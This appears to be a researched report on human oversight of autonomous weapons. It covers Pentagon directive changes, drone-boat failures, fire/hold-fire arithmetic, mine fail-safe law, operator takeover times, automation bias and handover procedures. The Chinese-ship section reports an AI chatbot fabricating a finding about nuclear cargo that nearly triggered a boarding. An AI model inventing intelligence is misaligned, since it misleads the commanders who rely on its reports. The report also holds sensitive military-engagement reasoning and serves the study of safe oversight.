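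### The Pentagon's lost-link clause, and its removal

From 2012 until January 2023, the US Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons aboard or integrated with uncrewed platforms to be designed not to select and attack new targets if communications degraded or failed. Under this rule, the armed drone in the example could finish its attack on the truck but could not switch to another vehicle.

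The clause was one of the conditions a weapon had to meet to avoid senior review. Under the 2012 directive, senior officials could still approve weapons that didn't meet those conditions. The directive therefore didn't strictly ban a drone built to search for new targets after losing its link, but the drone would have had to pass that review.

The 2023 text does not include the clause. The corresponding paragraph, which exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, does not mention communications. Other changes also affect what a weapon does when it loses contact.

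| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select and attack new targets | No specific clause |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the attack or "seek" operator input before continuing | End the attack or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
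| Strength of the assurance | Testing and training "will ensure" this | Testing and training "will provide sufficient confidence" of this |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | On the crewed base or platform they defend | May be elsewhere on a network |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" makes the rule stricter for a weapon that has lost its link. Read literally, the 2012 wording might have allowed a munition to send a question, get no reply because of jamming, and continue. The 2023 wording requires a reply before it continues, and also adds a limit on area. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

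Other changes loosened the rules. Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". He also notes that the 2012 exemption for defensive weapons kept people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Under the 2023 text, a supervised weapon can defend a base from a distance without senior review. If its link fails, nobody may be close enough to shut it down, so its built-in behaviour matters more.

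No specific explanation for dropping the lost-link clause appears to be public. Scharre's annotated comparison does not discuss the deletion, though he commented only on the changes he considered most significant. An assessment by Human Rights Watch (2023) does not mention it either, but does report an explanation for a related deletion. The 2012 text also warned of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An unnamed official told civil society groups that the department removed "control" from that phrase "for technical accuracy", because people had asked how control differed from judgment.

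The department gave broader reasons for the revision. The official news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) cited advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment, and described the core of the directive as unchanged. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities policy, called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

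The drafters may have thought the clause redundant. A semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to attack only targets an operator has selected, so a drone designed to pick new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and goes to senior review anyway. The two texts therefore have much the same effect on weapons deliberately designed to behave this way.

They differ more on accidents. Suppose the tracker loses the truck when the link fails, and a software error makes it lock on to a passing van. Nobody intended this, so the drone still counts as semi-autonomous under the 2023 definition. The general duties to minimise failures and keep attacks within their limits still apply. But the 2012 text required engineers to design against this specific behaviour, which testers could check by cutting the link and watching the weapon. The update to the directive that the White House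 ordered in June 2026 could restore the clause with little drawback, since the clause would not stop a weapon from finishing an authorised attack.

### Boats that stopped in the wrong place

A US Navy test of drone boats off California in May 2025 showed why stopping is not always safe. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that November that more than a dozen boats using Anduril's software had failed during the test. The boats rejected commands and idled as a fail-safe, which left them motionless and hazardous to other vessels. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and do not point to fundamental flaws.

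Two drone boats from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, then collided in July, also off California. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, reported that one boat stalled unexpectedly and the other hit its starboard side while officials were trying to fix a software problem. In the footage, according to The Maritime Executive (2025), a black boat approached at high speed, hit a wave, rode over the front deck of a motionless grey boat and appeared to continue on its course.

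Reuters says the grey boat stalled but does not attribute this to a fail-safe, so the collision isn't direct evidence that a fail-safe backfired. The danger is the same either way, because a boat without propulsion depends on other vessels to avoid it. Engineers can reduce the risk by having a stopped boat broadcast its position and having other drones slow down when they receive the signal. They could also let a boat with a software fault keep enough basic steering to move out of a busy channel.

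Some weeks before the collision, a BlackSea drone boat had the opposite problem when it suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, Reuters reported, following an earlier story by DefenseScoop. The support boat capsized, and rescuers recovered its captain from the water. The captain declined medical attention. The drone should have stayed idle. A boat under tow should arguably have a physical switch that cuts its engine, because a software command to stay idle gives little protection when the software is at fault.

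The causes of the collision and the towing accident remain uncertain. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the incidents. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the causes, but a spokesperson said it tests drones through a "competitive and iterative approach".

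Two people told Reuters that after the collision the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. The company supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris declined to comment on the contract but said it stands behind the safety of its product. The pause does not show that L3Harris's software caused the crash.

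### When holding fire is the more dangerous choice

Holding fire is often safe for an attack drone, since the attack can usually be delayed. But if a gun defending a ship holds fire, it may let a missile through. Simple arithmetic shows when each choice does less harm.

Let *p* be the probability that an approaching object is friendly. If the gun fires, the expected harm is *p* multiplied by the harm of hitting a friend. If it holds fire, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) multiplied by the harm of letting a real attacker through. The gun should hold fire when:

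*p* × harm of hitting a friend > (1 − *p*) × harm of letting an attacker through

If hitting a friend is *r* times as bad as letting an attacker through, the condition simplifies to *p* > 1 / (1 + *r*). When the two harms are equal, *r* is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so the gun should hold fire if the object is more likely friendly than hostile. If hitting a friend is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1.

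Suppose an object has a 20% chance of being friendly. If hitting a friend and failing to hit an enemy each count as one unit of harm, firing has an expected harm of 0.2 and holding fire 0.8, so the gun should fire. If hitting a friend counts as nine units, the expected harm of firing rises to 1.8 while holding fire stays at 0.8, so the gun should hold fire on the same evidence.

A gun that sometimes misses has the same threshold as one that always hits, provided that it is equally likely to hit a friend and an attacker. At a 70% hit rate, the risk to friends and the harm prevented by stopping attackers both fall to 70% of what they would be if the gun never missed, so their ratio stays the same.

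Suppose the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft fails, so the gun can track objects but cannot tell which are friendly. Thirty missiles are approaching and two friendly jets are returning to the ship. Without other information, each object has a 2 in 32 chance of being friendly, or about 0.06, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the gun should fire. With four jets, the chance rises to 4 in 34, or about 0.12, and the gun should hold fire. On a quiet patrol, where nearly everything in the sky is friendly, the chance is far above the threshold and the gun should also hold fire. If the manufacturer sets one permanent response to this fault, it will be wrong in some of these situations.

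For this reason it makes sense for the commander to set the default before each mission and change it as the situation changes. A ship might normally be set to hold fire after an identification fault, but be switched to firing after one when a large attack begins. The crew then needs to know which setting is active, and friendly pilots need to know which approach routes to avoid.

The calculation has serious limits. The estimate of *p* may come from the same equipment that has just failed. If the software gives objects a 5% chance of being friendly, but 15% of such objects turn out to be friendly, a gun with a threshold of 0.1 will fire when it should hold fire. The nine-to-one ratio is a moral and military judgment that no sensor can measure, and it should change with what the attacker is likely to hit. The formula also leaves out other options, such as turning the ship or waiting two seconds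 for another radar sweep. It does not replace the legal duty to take precautions to spare civilians, who may be aboard an aircraft belonging to neither side.

### What mine law requires of a fail-safe

States had to deal with weapons they could not control long before they had AI, because the person who lays a mine usually has no way to control it afterwards. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose from their moorings, and torpedoes once they had missed their target. Fail-safe mechanisms like these can themselves fail.

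These rules resemble a lost-link sequence. Each names an event, such as a broken mooring cable, and requires the weapon to change without anyone sending a command. However, the convention did not specify how reliable the mechanism had to be. States whose mines did not yet meet the standard promised only to convert them as soon as possible.

Amended Protocol II was adopted in 1996 under the same UN weapons convention that hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. It added numerical limits on failures for anti-personnel mines delivered remotely, for example by artillery or aircraft. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that at most 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The backup typically relies on a battery that the mine needs to function and that eventually runs out.

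The protocol sets no separate failure rate for the backup, but the two limits imply one. Suppose a force scatters 1,000 mines and the self-destruct mechanism performs only as well as the protocol requires. Up to 100 mines remain after 30 days, and by day 120 only one may still work. The backup must therefore disable at least 99 of those 100, which means that it may fail in at most 1% of the mines that did not self-destruct:

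0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

A more reliable self-destruct mechanism would allow a less reliable backup. If only 1% of mines failed to self-destruct, the backup could fail in 10% of those and the force would still meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. Fewer mines would also depend on the backup if some that had not self-destructed by day 30 did so by day 120.

The 1% applies only to mines whose self-destruct mechanism has already failed. A backup that works in 99% of all mines may not be good enough if it shares a part with the self-destruct mechanism. For example, if both depend on the same clock and it stops in 5 of every 1,000 mines, those five could stay live, which is five times the limit. A battery that runs down is a good backup because it doesn't need a clock, a signal or working software.

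The same approach could work for the loitering munition in the forest. Its software could trigger self-destruction after thirty minutes, and a separate battery for the fuse could run out after forty. If the software froze, the fuse would still lose power. But the explosive would remain in the wreck, so soldiers would have to treat the wreck as dangerous.

A time limit does not make a weapon better at distinguishing civilians from soldiers. For its first 30 days, a mine that meets the protocol can kill a child as easily as a soldier. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

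The mine rules still show that states can agree on a measurable standard for fail-safe behaviour, which Directive 3000.09 lacks. Proving that a weapon meets such a standard takes many tests. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 weapons stay live, testers would need about 3,000 trials with no failures. If each munition cost $50,000, the trials would use up $150 million of munitions.

Testing the two mechanisms separately takes far fewer trials. About 30 trials without a failure would support a 10% limit on the first mechanism's failure rate, and about 300 would support a 1% limit on the backup's. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the mechanisms fail independently. Separate tests can easily miss a shared weakness, such as a clock that stops in extreme cold, so engineers also have to trace which parts, power supplies and software the two mechanisms share.

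## How quickly and how well can a person take over?

When a weapon makes an error that its fail-safe behaviour cannot detect, a person has to notice it in time to act. That person may have been watching an uneventful screen for three hours.

### The time budget

An operator who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act. If the operator is far from the machine, the delay on the link adds to the total:

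time needed = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + link delay

The time available is shorter than it looks, because the machine also needs time to carry out the command:

time available = time until the harm occurs − time the machine needs

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in about 67 seconds. If the crew must launch an interceptor at least 25 seconds before that, about 42 seconds remain for people. An invented but plausible crew might use them like this:

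| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An alarm sounds and the operator finds the right track on the screen | 3 |
| Understanding | The operator checks speed, heading, identification signals and the list of friendly flights | 15 |
| Deciding | The officer in charge hears the operator's report and gives an order | 8 |
| Acting | The operator selects the track and confirms the launch | 3 |
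| Link delay | None, because the crew is aboard the ship | 0 |
| Total | | 29 |

This crew has about 13 seconds to spare. If the missile flies at 900 metres a second, it arrives in about 22 seconds, which is less time than the interceptor needs. That leaves no time for people to act, and the defence fails even if the computer launches at the moment of detection.

Detecting the missile earlier would help. The required detection range is the missile's speed multiplied by the total time that people and machine need. For the faster missile, that is 900 m/s × (29 + 25) s, or about 49 kilometres. But a missile skimming the waves may stay below the radar's horizon until it is within about 30 kilometres. In that case, no training or screen design will give the crew time to approve each shot. They have to decide beforehand whether to put a faster-reacting gun such as Phalanx in automatic mode.

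An average time within the 42-second limit isn't enough either. If crews take 29 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 8, and their times follow a bell curve, about 5% of them will exceed the limit. Real reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so the true share would probably be higher.

Link delay matters most in the last seconds of an attack. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes roughly a quarter of a second to arrive. The picture and the operator's command each make this trip, so the link adds about half a second before any processing. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, says that even someone paying perfect attention takes about half a second to act on a problem after seeing it. Together these delays take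 up about one second of a four-second dive, not counting any time the operator needs to think.

### What watching does to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Engineers automate what they can, which leaves people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance research suggesting that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

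Taking over also becomes harder because operators who seldom do the job by hand get worse at it. The machine also tends to return control when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge noted that operators in industrial plants came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A drone operator responding to an alarm gets no such warm-up. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

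Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this loss of awareness in 1995. Their participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, at levels of automation that ranged from none to full. The system then failed, and they had to continue alone. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They knew the basic facts about as well as the others but had a poorer understanding of what the facts meant. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation, which kept people involved in the choices. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

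Skill fade affects some skills more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

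If this holds for drone crews, an operator who takes back control of an armed drone may steer it well but be unsure where it is, or which of two trucks the commander approved. A drill that tests only steering would not reveal that uncertainty.

### What driving studies can and can't tell armed forces

Researchers have measured takeover far more often in cars than in weapons. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies in which drivers took back control from an automated car. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations, when the car alerted them by sound or vibration, and when they had already done one takeover in the same experiment.

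These times usually end at the driver's first response, such as touching the brake or turning the wheel, but good control takes longer. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) told 26 drivers to take over when they felt ready, with no emergency, and some took more than 20 seconds.

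The pattern probably holds for military operators too, since military service doesn't make a silent alert easier to notice. The numbers apply much less well. A driver sees the road directly, has practised braking for years and rarely needs permission to act, whereas a drone operator sees through a camera, may have to identify a vehicle from a few pixels and often needs a commander's approval. In many of the driving experiments, the car also signalled the driver to take over, but a targeting system that has mistaken a tractor for a tank gives no such signal. The figure of 2.7 seconds is therefore best treated as a lower limit on the time needed to notice and make a first movement, and it is almost no guide to how long an operator needs to understand a battlefield.

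The armed forces have some advantages because they select and train their operators, who work in teams and drill the same emergency many times. A ship's crew may well do better than an ordinary driver at a task it has rehearsed.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen objects to treating driving as just perceiving and reacting, because drivers constantly judge what other people intend, such as whether a cyclist who avoids eye contact will stop. Military operations also depend on this kind of coordination, and in war the enemy tries to mislead. He suggests that war may differ from peacetime tests even more than the roads people drive on differ from those that self-driving cars can handle.

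Direct evidence on soldiers is limited. Published experiments that time serving personnel as they take back control of an AI-enabled weapon are hard to find, and this does not seem to have changed in 2025 or 2026. Armed forces may have such data and keep it secret.

### One operator, several drones

Supervising several machines at once tightens the budget, because a drone in trouble may have to wait its turn. A common way to estimate how many drones one person can handle compares the time a drone can safely go without attention (neglect time) with the time the operator spends on it at each visit (interaction time):

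number of drones = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each drone can manage alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an operator can handle five drones (4 ÷ 1 + 1). This assumes that the operator always turns to the right drone at once and immediately knows what it is doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the time drones spend waiting because the operator is busy, is getting reoriented or has not noticed that they need help. If waiting adds one minute to each visit, the estimate falls to three drones (4 ÷ 2 + 1).

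In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, including these waits cut the predicted number of drones an operator could control by up to 67%, mainly because of loss of awareness. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% for highly automated systems that act unless the operator objects, even though these should need much less attention.

In an earlier experiment, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to monitor 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, performance and awareness dropped significantly. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance suffers once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. Planners can measure how busy operators are during an exercise.

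Both studies dealt with a fairly steady flow of work. But failures can come all at once, for example when a jammer affects every drone in the area. If five drones each need a minute of one operator's attention at the same moment, the last one waits four minutes. A force that sets its staffing by an ordinary day will have too few operators when many drones fail together.

### Why wrong advice is hard to notice

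Decision-support software gives people extra time to correct an error, but that time is useful only if they realise that something is wrong. A wrong recommendation appears on a map as a symbol that looks like the correct ones, so people may notice the error within seconds, years later, or never.

Experience makes this worse, because most of an aid's advice is right. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students carry out simulated flight tasks, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The students who had the aid showed both of the usual forms of automation bias. When it failed to announce an event, they responded correctly about 59% of the time, against 97% for students who read the same instruments without an aid. When it recommended a wrong action, about 65% followed the advice, although the instruments contradicted it.

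Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and how reliable the aid was said to be also affected how much people deferred to it.

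The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the size of the effect may differ among trained officers. Still, the curve suggests that a short introductory course could do harm if it makes people confident in the software before they know how it fails.

In intelligence work, the reviewer may also be unable to see where a claim came from. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (*Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, 2026) that bad officers have always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

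Time pressure can turn a review into a formality. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked suspected Hamas members as targets, despite evidence of errors in up to 10% of cases. The magazine's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military disputed this account and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the reported time is right, reviewers had less time for each target than the ship's crew had in the missile example.

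### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US commanders received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The error began when an analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which summarised CNN's reporting, the chatbot drew on classified and public information and made up the conclusion about nuclear components. The analyst did not notice, used AI again to format the finding as a normal intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command, where commanders treated it as accurate. The formatting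 removed a clue that might have led a reader to ask how the analyst knew.

Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the report more closely. According to CNN's story, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), they found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of AI, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation.

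People caught the error by going back to the evidence behind the report. It is unclear from the published accounts what prompted them to look. They had more time than a ship's crew has against a missile, since a boarding takes hours to prepare and a cargo ship cannot go far in that time. The same false report would have been much harder to correct if commanders had used it to choose a missile target.

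The story relies on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is a judgment about what China would have done. CNN's sources also warned that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. We therefore can't infer much from one late catch about how many such errors get through.

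### The school in Minab

Nobody caught the error in time when a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* estimates that 120 children were killed, while Keating puts the toll at more than 150, most of them children. The United States had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. But in March a US official confirmed that an initial investigation pointed to an American strike and said the cause was probably an intelligence error (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

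The building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that The Decoder summarised, the analyst recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, and the information never reached commanders. US forces have an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for the school.

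AI's role in the Iran school strike is disputed. US forces used Maven to plan the opening strikes, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Maven as a contributing factor, alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, although the article's headline mentions only AI. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

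These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The wrong label was in the database before Maven used it, so the original mistake was human. Maven could still have contributed if its speed, or people's trust in it, made a fresh check less likely. To find out, investigators would need to know who looked at this target in the days before the strike, what they saw and how long they had. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

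The pace of the campaign gives some support to those who blame reliance on AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Reviewers had longer than that for each target, because staff work in parallel and Central Command had reviewed targets before the war. If twenty teams had shared the work that day, each would have had almost half an hour per target. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

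However, more time alone would not have been enough. Semafor points out that reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare old satellite pictures with new ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The building had passed several slower reviews before the war. Someone needed to look at a different source and have a reason to do so.

Lawfare argues that this was the kind of mistake the Pentagon had earlier worked to prevent. The department hired about 166 people for that work after publishing an action plan on civilian harm in August 2022. A person whose job is to look for schools can do so without waiting for the targeting software to show signs of trouble.

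Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports. According to Keating, Palantir has also upgraded its system to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. If the new check reads the same outdated database, it will repeat the error, just as two self-destruct mechanisms can fail together if they share a clock. Some targeting experts have proposed automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, which would at least provide an independent source.

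### Certifying beforehand or intervening during the attack

Cummings argues that an operator who must watch an autonomous weapon and abort an attack if necessary is likely to fail, because the task combines time pressure, stress and too much information. Many people want "meaningful human control" over such weapons, often in this form. A person who makes the decision to fire can also be wrong. In 1994, two US fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

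In her view, people exercise the most meaningful control before an attack, when they decide which targets to strike and under what conditions. She therefore proposes two layers of "meaningful human certification". A senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate. The developer and the armed service prove in rigorous tests that the weapon can identify and attack such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She argues that a Tomahawk cruise missile aimed at a well-mapped building meets this standard and outperforms a pilot.

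In 2019 Cummings considered computer vision far too unreliable for releasing AI weapons on moving targets, and she wanted people to keep identifying such targets. Image recognition has improved since then, but her standard still applies. A developer has to show that the weapon performs better than people under realistic conditions.

The weakness of certification is that the target itself may be wrong. Cummings acknowledges this, citing the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. Faulty maps and a flawed review had produced the wrong coordinates, and the strike hit the place its planners had chosen, so a more accurate weapon would not have helped. Minab appears to have been a similar failure.

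Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), researchers at the Dutch institute TNO, also argue for keeping a live means of intervention in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. They explain that people have more time to think when they exercise control before a mission, but must rely on older information than they would have during it. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using live control for last-minute adjustments. Live control allows people to respond if a bus stops beside the target after launch, which a certificate issued the previous week cannot take into account.

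Like Cummings, the TNO researchers worry about giving people impossible tasks. They argue that people have control only when they have enough time and awareness to use it. Otherwise the operator becomes a scapegoat for a bad design, like a driver whose car hands back control during a motorway emergency. The Patriot missile crews involved in shooting down allied aircraft in 2003 faced a version of this problem.

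A rough calculation shows where a live veto is worth having. Suppose a certified weapon chooses the wrong target in 10 of 1,000 attacks. The operator stops half of those but also mistakenly stops 2% of the 990 correct attacks, or about 20. If the weapon is a loitering munition, the veto prevents five wrong strikes, and the force can usually repeat the 20 correct attacks that were stopped. Most commanders should accept this. If the weapon is a gun defending a ship, the operator has stopped it from firing at 20 incoming missiles, which could sink the ship.

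The veto's value therefore depends on how often operators catch real errors, how often they stop correct attacks, and how much harm each mistake does. When operators have less time than they need to intervene, Cummings is clearly right that control has to come earlier. When they have minutes or hours, as with the Chinese ship, giving up live intervention would be reckless. A stop control is also useful against faults that take little judgment to recognize. Schraagen notes that the crew of a close-in ship gun could physically disable it if it stopped responding to commands, without having to identify anything on a radar screen.

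In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is a reason to test whether the people who approve decisions can detect errors before counting their approval as a safeguard.

### Training and displays that help

Letting people experience failures during training seems to work better than only warning them. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained 24 participants to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who saw the aid fail in training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. But not everyone with this training checked everything, and some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

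Displays that explain a recommendation can also help. Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested this with a simulated team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a main plan and an alternative. The main plan was the wrong choice in three of every eight missions. Participants chose better when the display also showed the agent's reasoning, and better still when it showed how uncertain the agent was. The additional information did not noticeably increase their workload.

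John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) found a similar benefit with 30 instructor pilots, who flew a simulator in icing conditions with a decision aid. Pilots who saw a continuously updated measure of the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. The benefit depends on the measure being accurate. An image-recognition model that mislabels snow-covered tractors with high confidence would mislead the operator with both the label and the confidence score.

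Other measures follow from the evidence on takeover times and awareness. Alerts should use sound or vibration as well as the screen. Operators who make some decisions themselves understand the situation better than those who only watch, although decisions then take somewhat longer. Decision-support software should show the date and source of the information behind each target. A label reading "imagery seven years old" would have given a reviewer in the Minab case a reason to ask for a new picture.

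Most of these experiments used students or civilian pilots, and none measured performance in combat. A unit can get more relevant numbers by introducing unannounced faults into its own exercises and timing each stage of the response. It should plan around the slowest crews rather than the average, and count unnoticed faults separately because they have no takeover time.

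## How is a mission handed back to people, and who is then in charge?

An operator who notices a fault in time still has to take control of the right machine, find out what state it is in, and have the authority to decide what it does next. In 2003, the crews of US Patriot air-defence batteries had trouble with each of these, and three airmen died.

### A handover, step by step

The sequence below combines aviation practice with lessons from accidents and is not any force's official checklist. Suppose the software on the armed drone from the lost-link example has been following a truck that a commander approved as a target. The truck drives under a bridge, a van comes out, and the software follows the van. The sensor operator, who works the camera, notices the mistake.

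1. Declare the fault. The sensor operator announces that the tracker has switched vehicles. Everyone who receives target data from the drone now knows not to act on it.
2. Assert control. The pilot says that she has control, turns off automatic tracking and waits for the sensor operator to confirm. Otherwise both might steer the camera, or neither.
3. Confirm the mode. The pilot reads aloud who is flying the aircraft, whether the missiles are armed, and what the drone will do if nobody touches anything.
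4. Rebuild the picture from independent sources. She checks the drone's position against a landmark and asks a ground patrol where the truck went. Replaying the tracker's own data is not enough, because the tracker is what failed.
5. Check the target and the authority again. The approval covered one truck. If the crew can't show that a vehicle is that truck, they need a new approval.
6. Continue, change or abandon the mission. The crew might attack under manual control, follow the truck without attacking, or fly home.
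7. Record what happened. The crew saves the time, the modes before and after, and the software version before anyone restarts the system and perhaps erases the evidence.

If a missile is already heading for the van, the crew should steer the missile away before doing anything else. A ship's crew with 42 seconds to stop an incoming missile also doesn't have time for seven steps. If the hold-fire setting has already been chosen, they only need to stop the gun and check its mode.

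Step 4 includes checking that a label on the screen still refers to the same object. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. Ding (2024) describes one reconstruction, in which the ship's Aegis system automatically gave the airliner a new track number. When the crew asked about the old number, it belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. That could explain why several crew members reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing.

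### How pilots and drone crews transfer control

Two pilots in one cockpit transfer control with a three-part exchange, which the US Federal Aviation Administration teaches to student pilots. The pilot handing over tells the other to take the controls, the other confirms having them, and the first repeats the confirmation. The first pilot keeps flying until the other has answered, so someone is always in charge of the aircraft.

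Drone crews hand over control at a distance. With the US Reaper, a crew near the runway usually handles take-off over a direct radio link, then passes the aircraft to a second crew who fly it by satellite, sometimes from another continent. The second crew has to match its settings to the aircraft's before the switch.

In April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying an unarmed Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, from a ground station with two similar consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera. The pilot's console froze, so he transferred control to the other one. The lever that had adjusted the camera there now controlled the engine, and it was in the position that cuts off fuel. The engine stopped and the drone crashed, though nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had not followed the checklist for switching consoles. It also cited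 the absence of an instructor from the ground station.

This is an example of mode confusion, in which a person believes a machine is in one mode when it is in another, so an ordinary command has an unexpected effect. The pilot had taken control, but he did not know what the lever now did.

### Safety pilots

When engineers test AI in a crewed aircraft, a safety pilot sits on board and can switch the AI off. The best-known case is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. AI software first flew the aircraft in December 2022 and flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in 2023. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the safety pilots did not have to switch off the AI during the dogfights. In May and June 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI agent in a Gripen E fighter, again with a safety pilot aboard.

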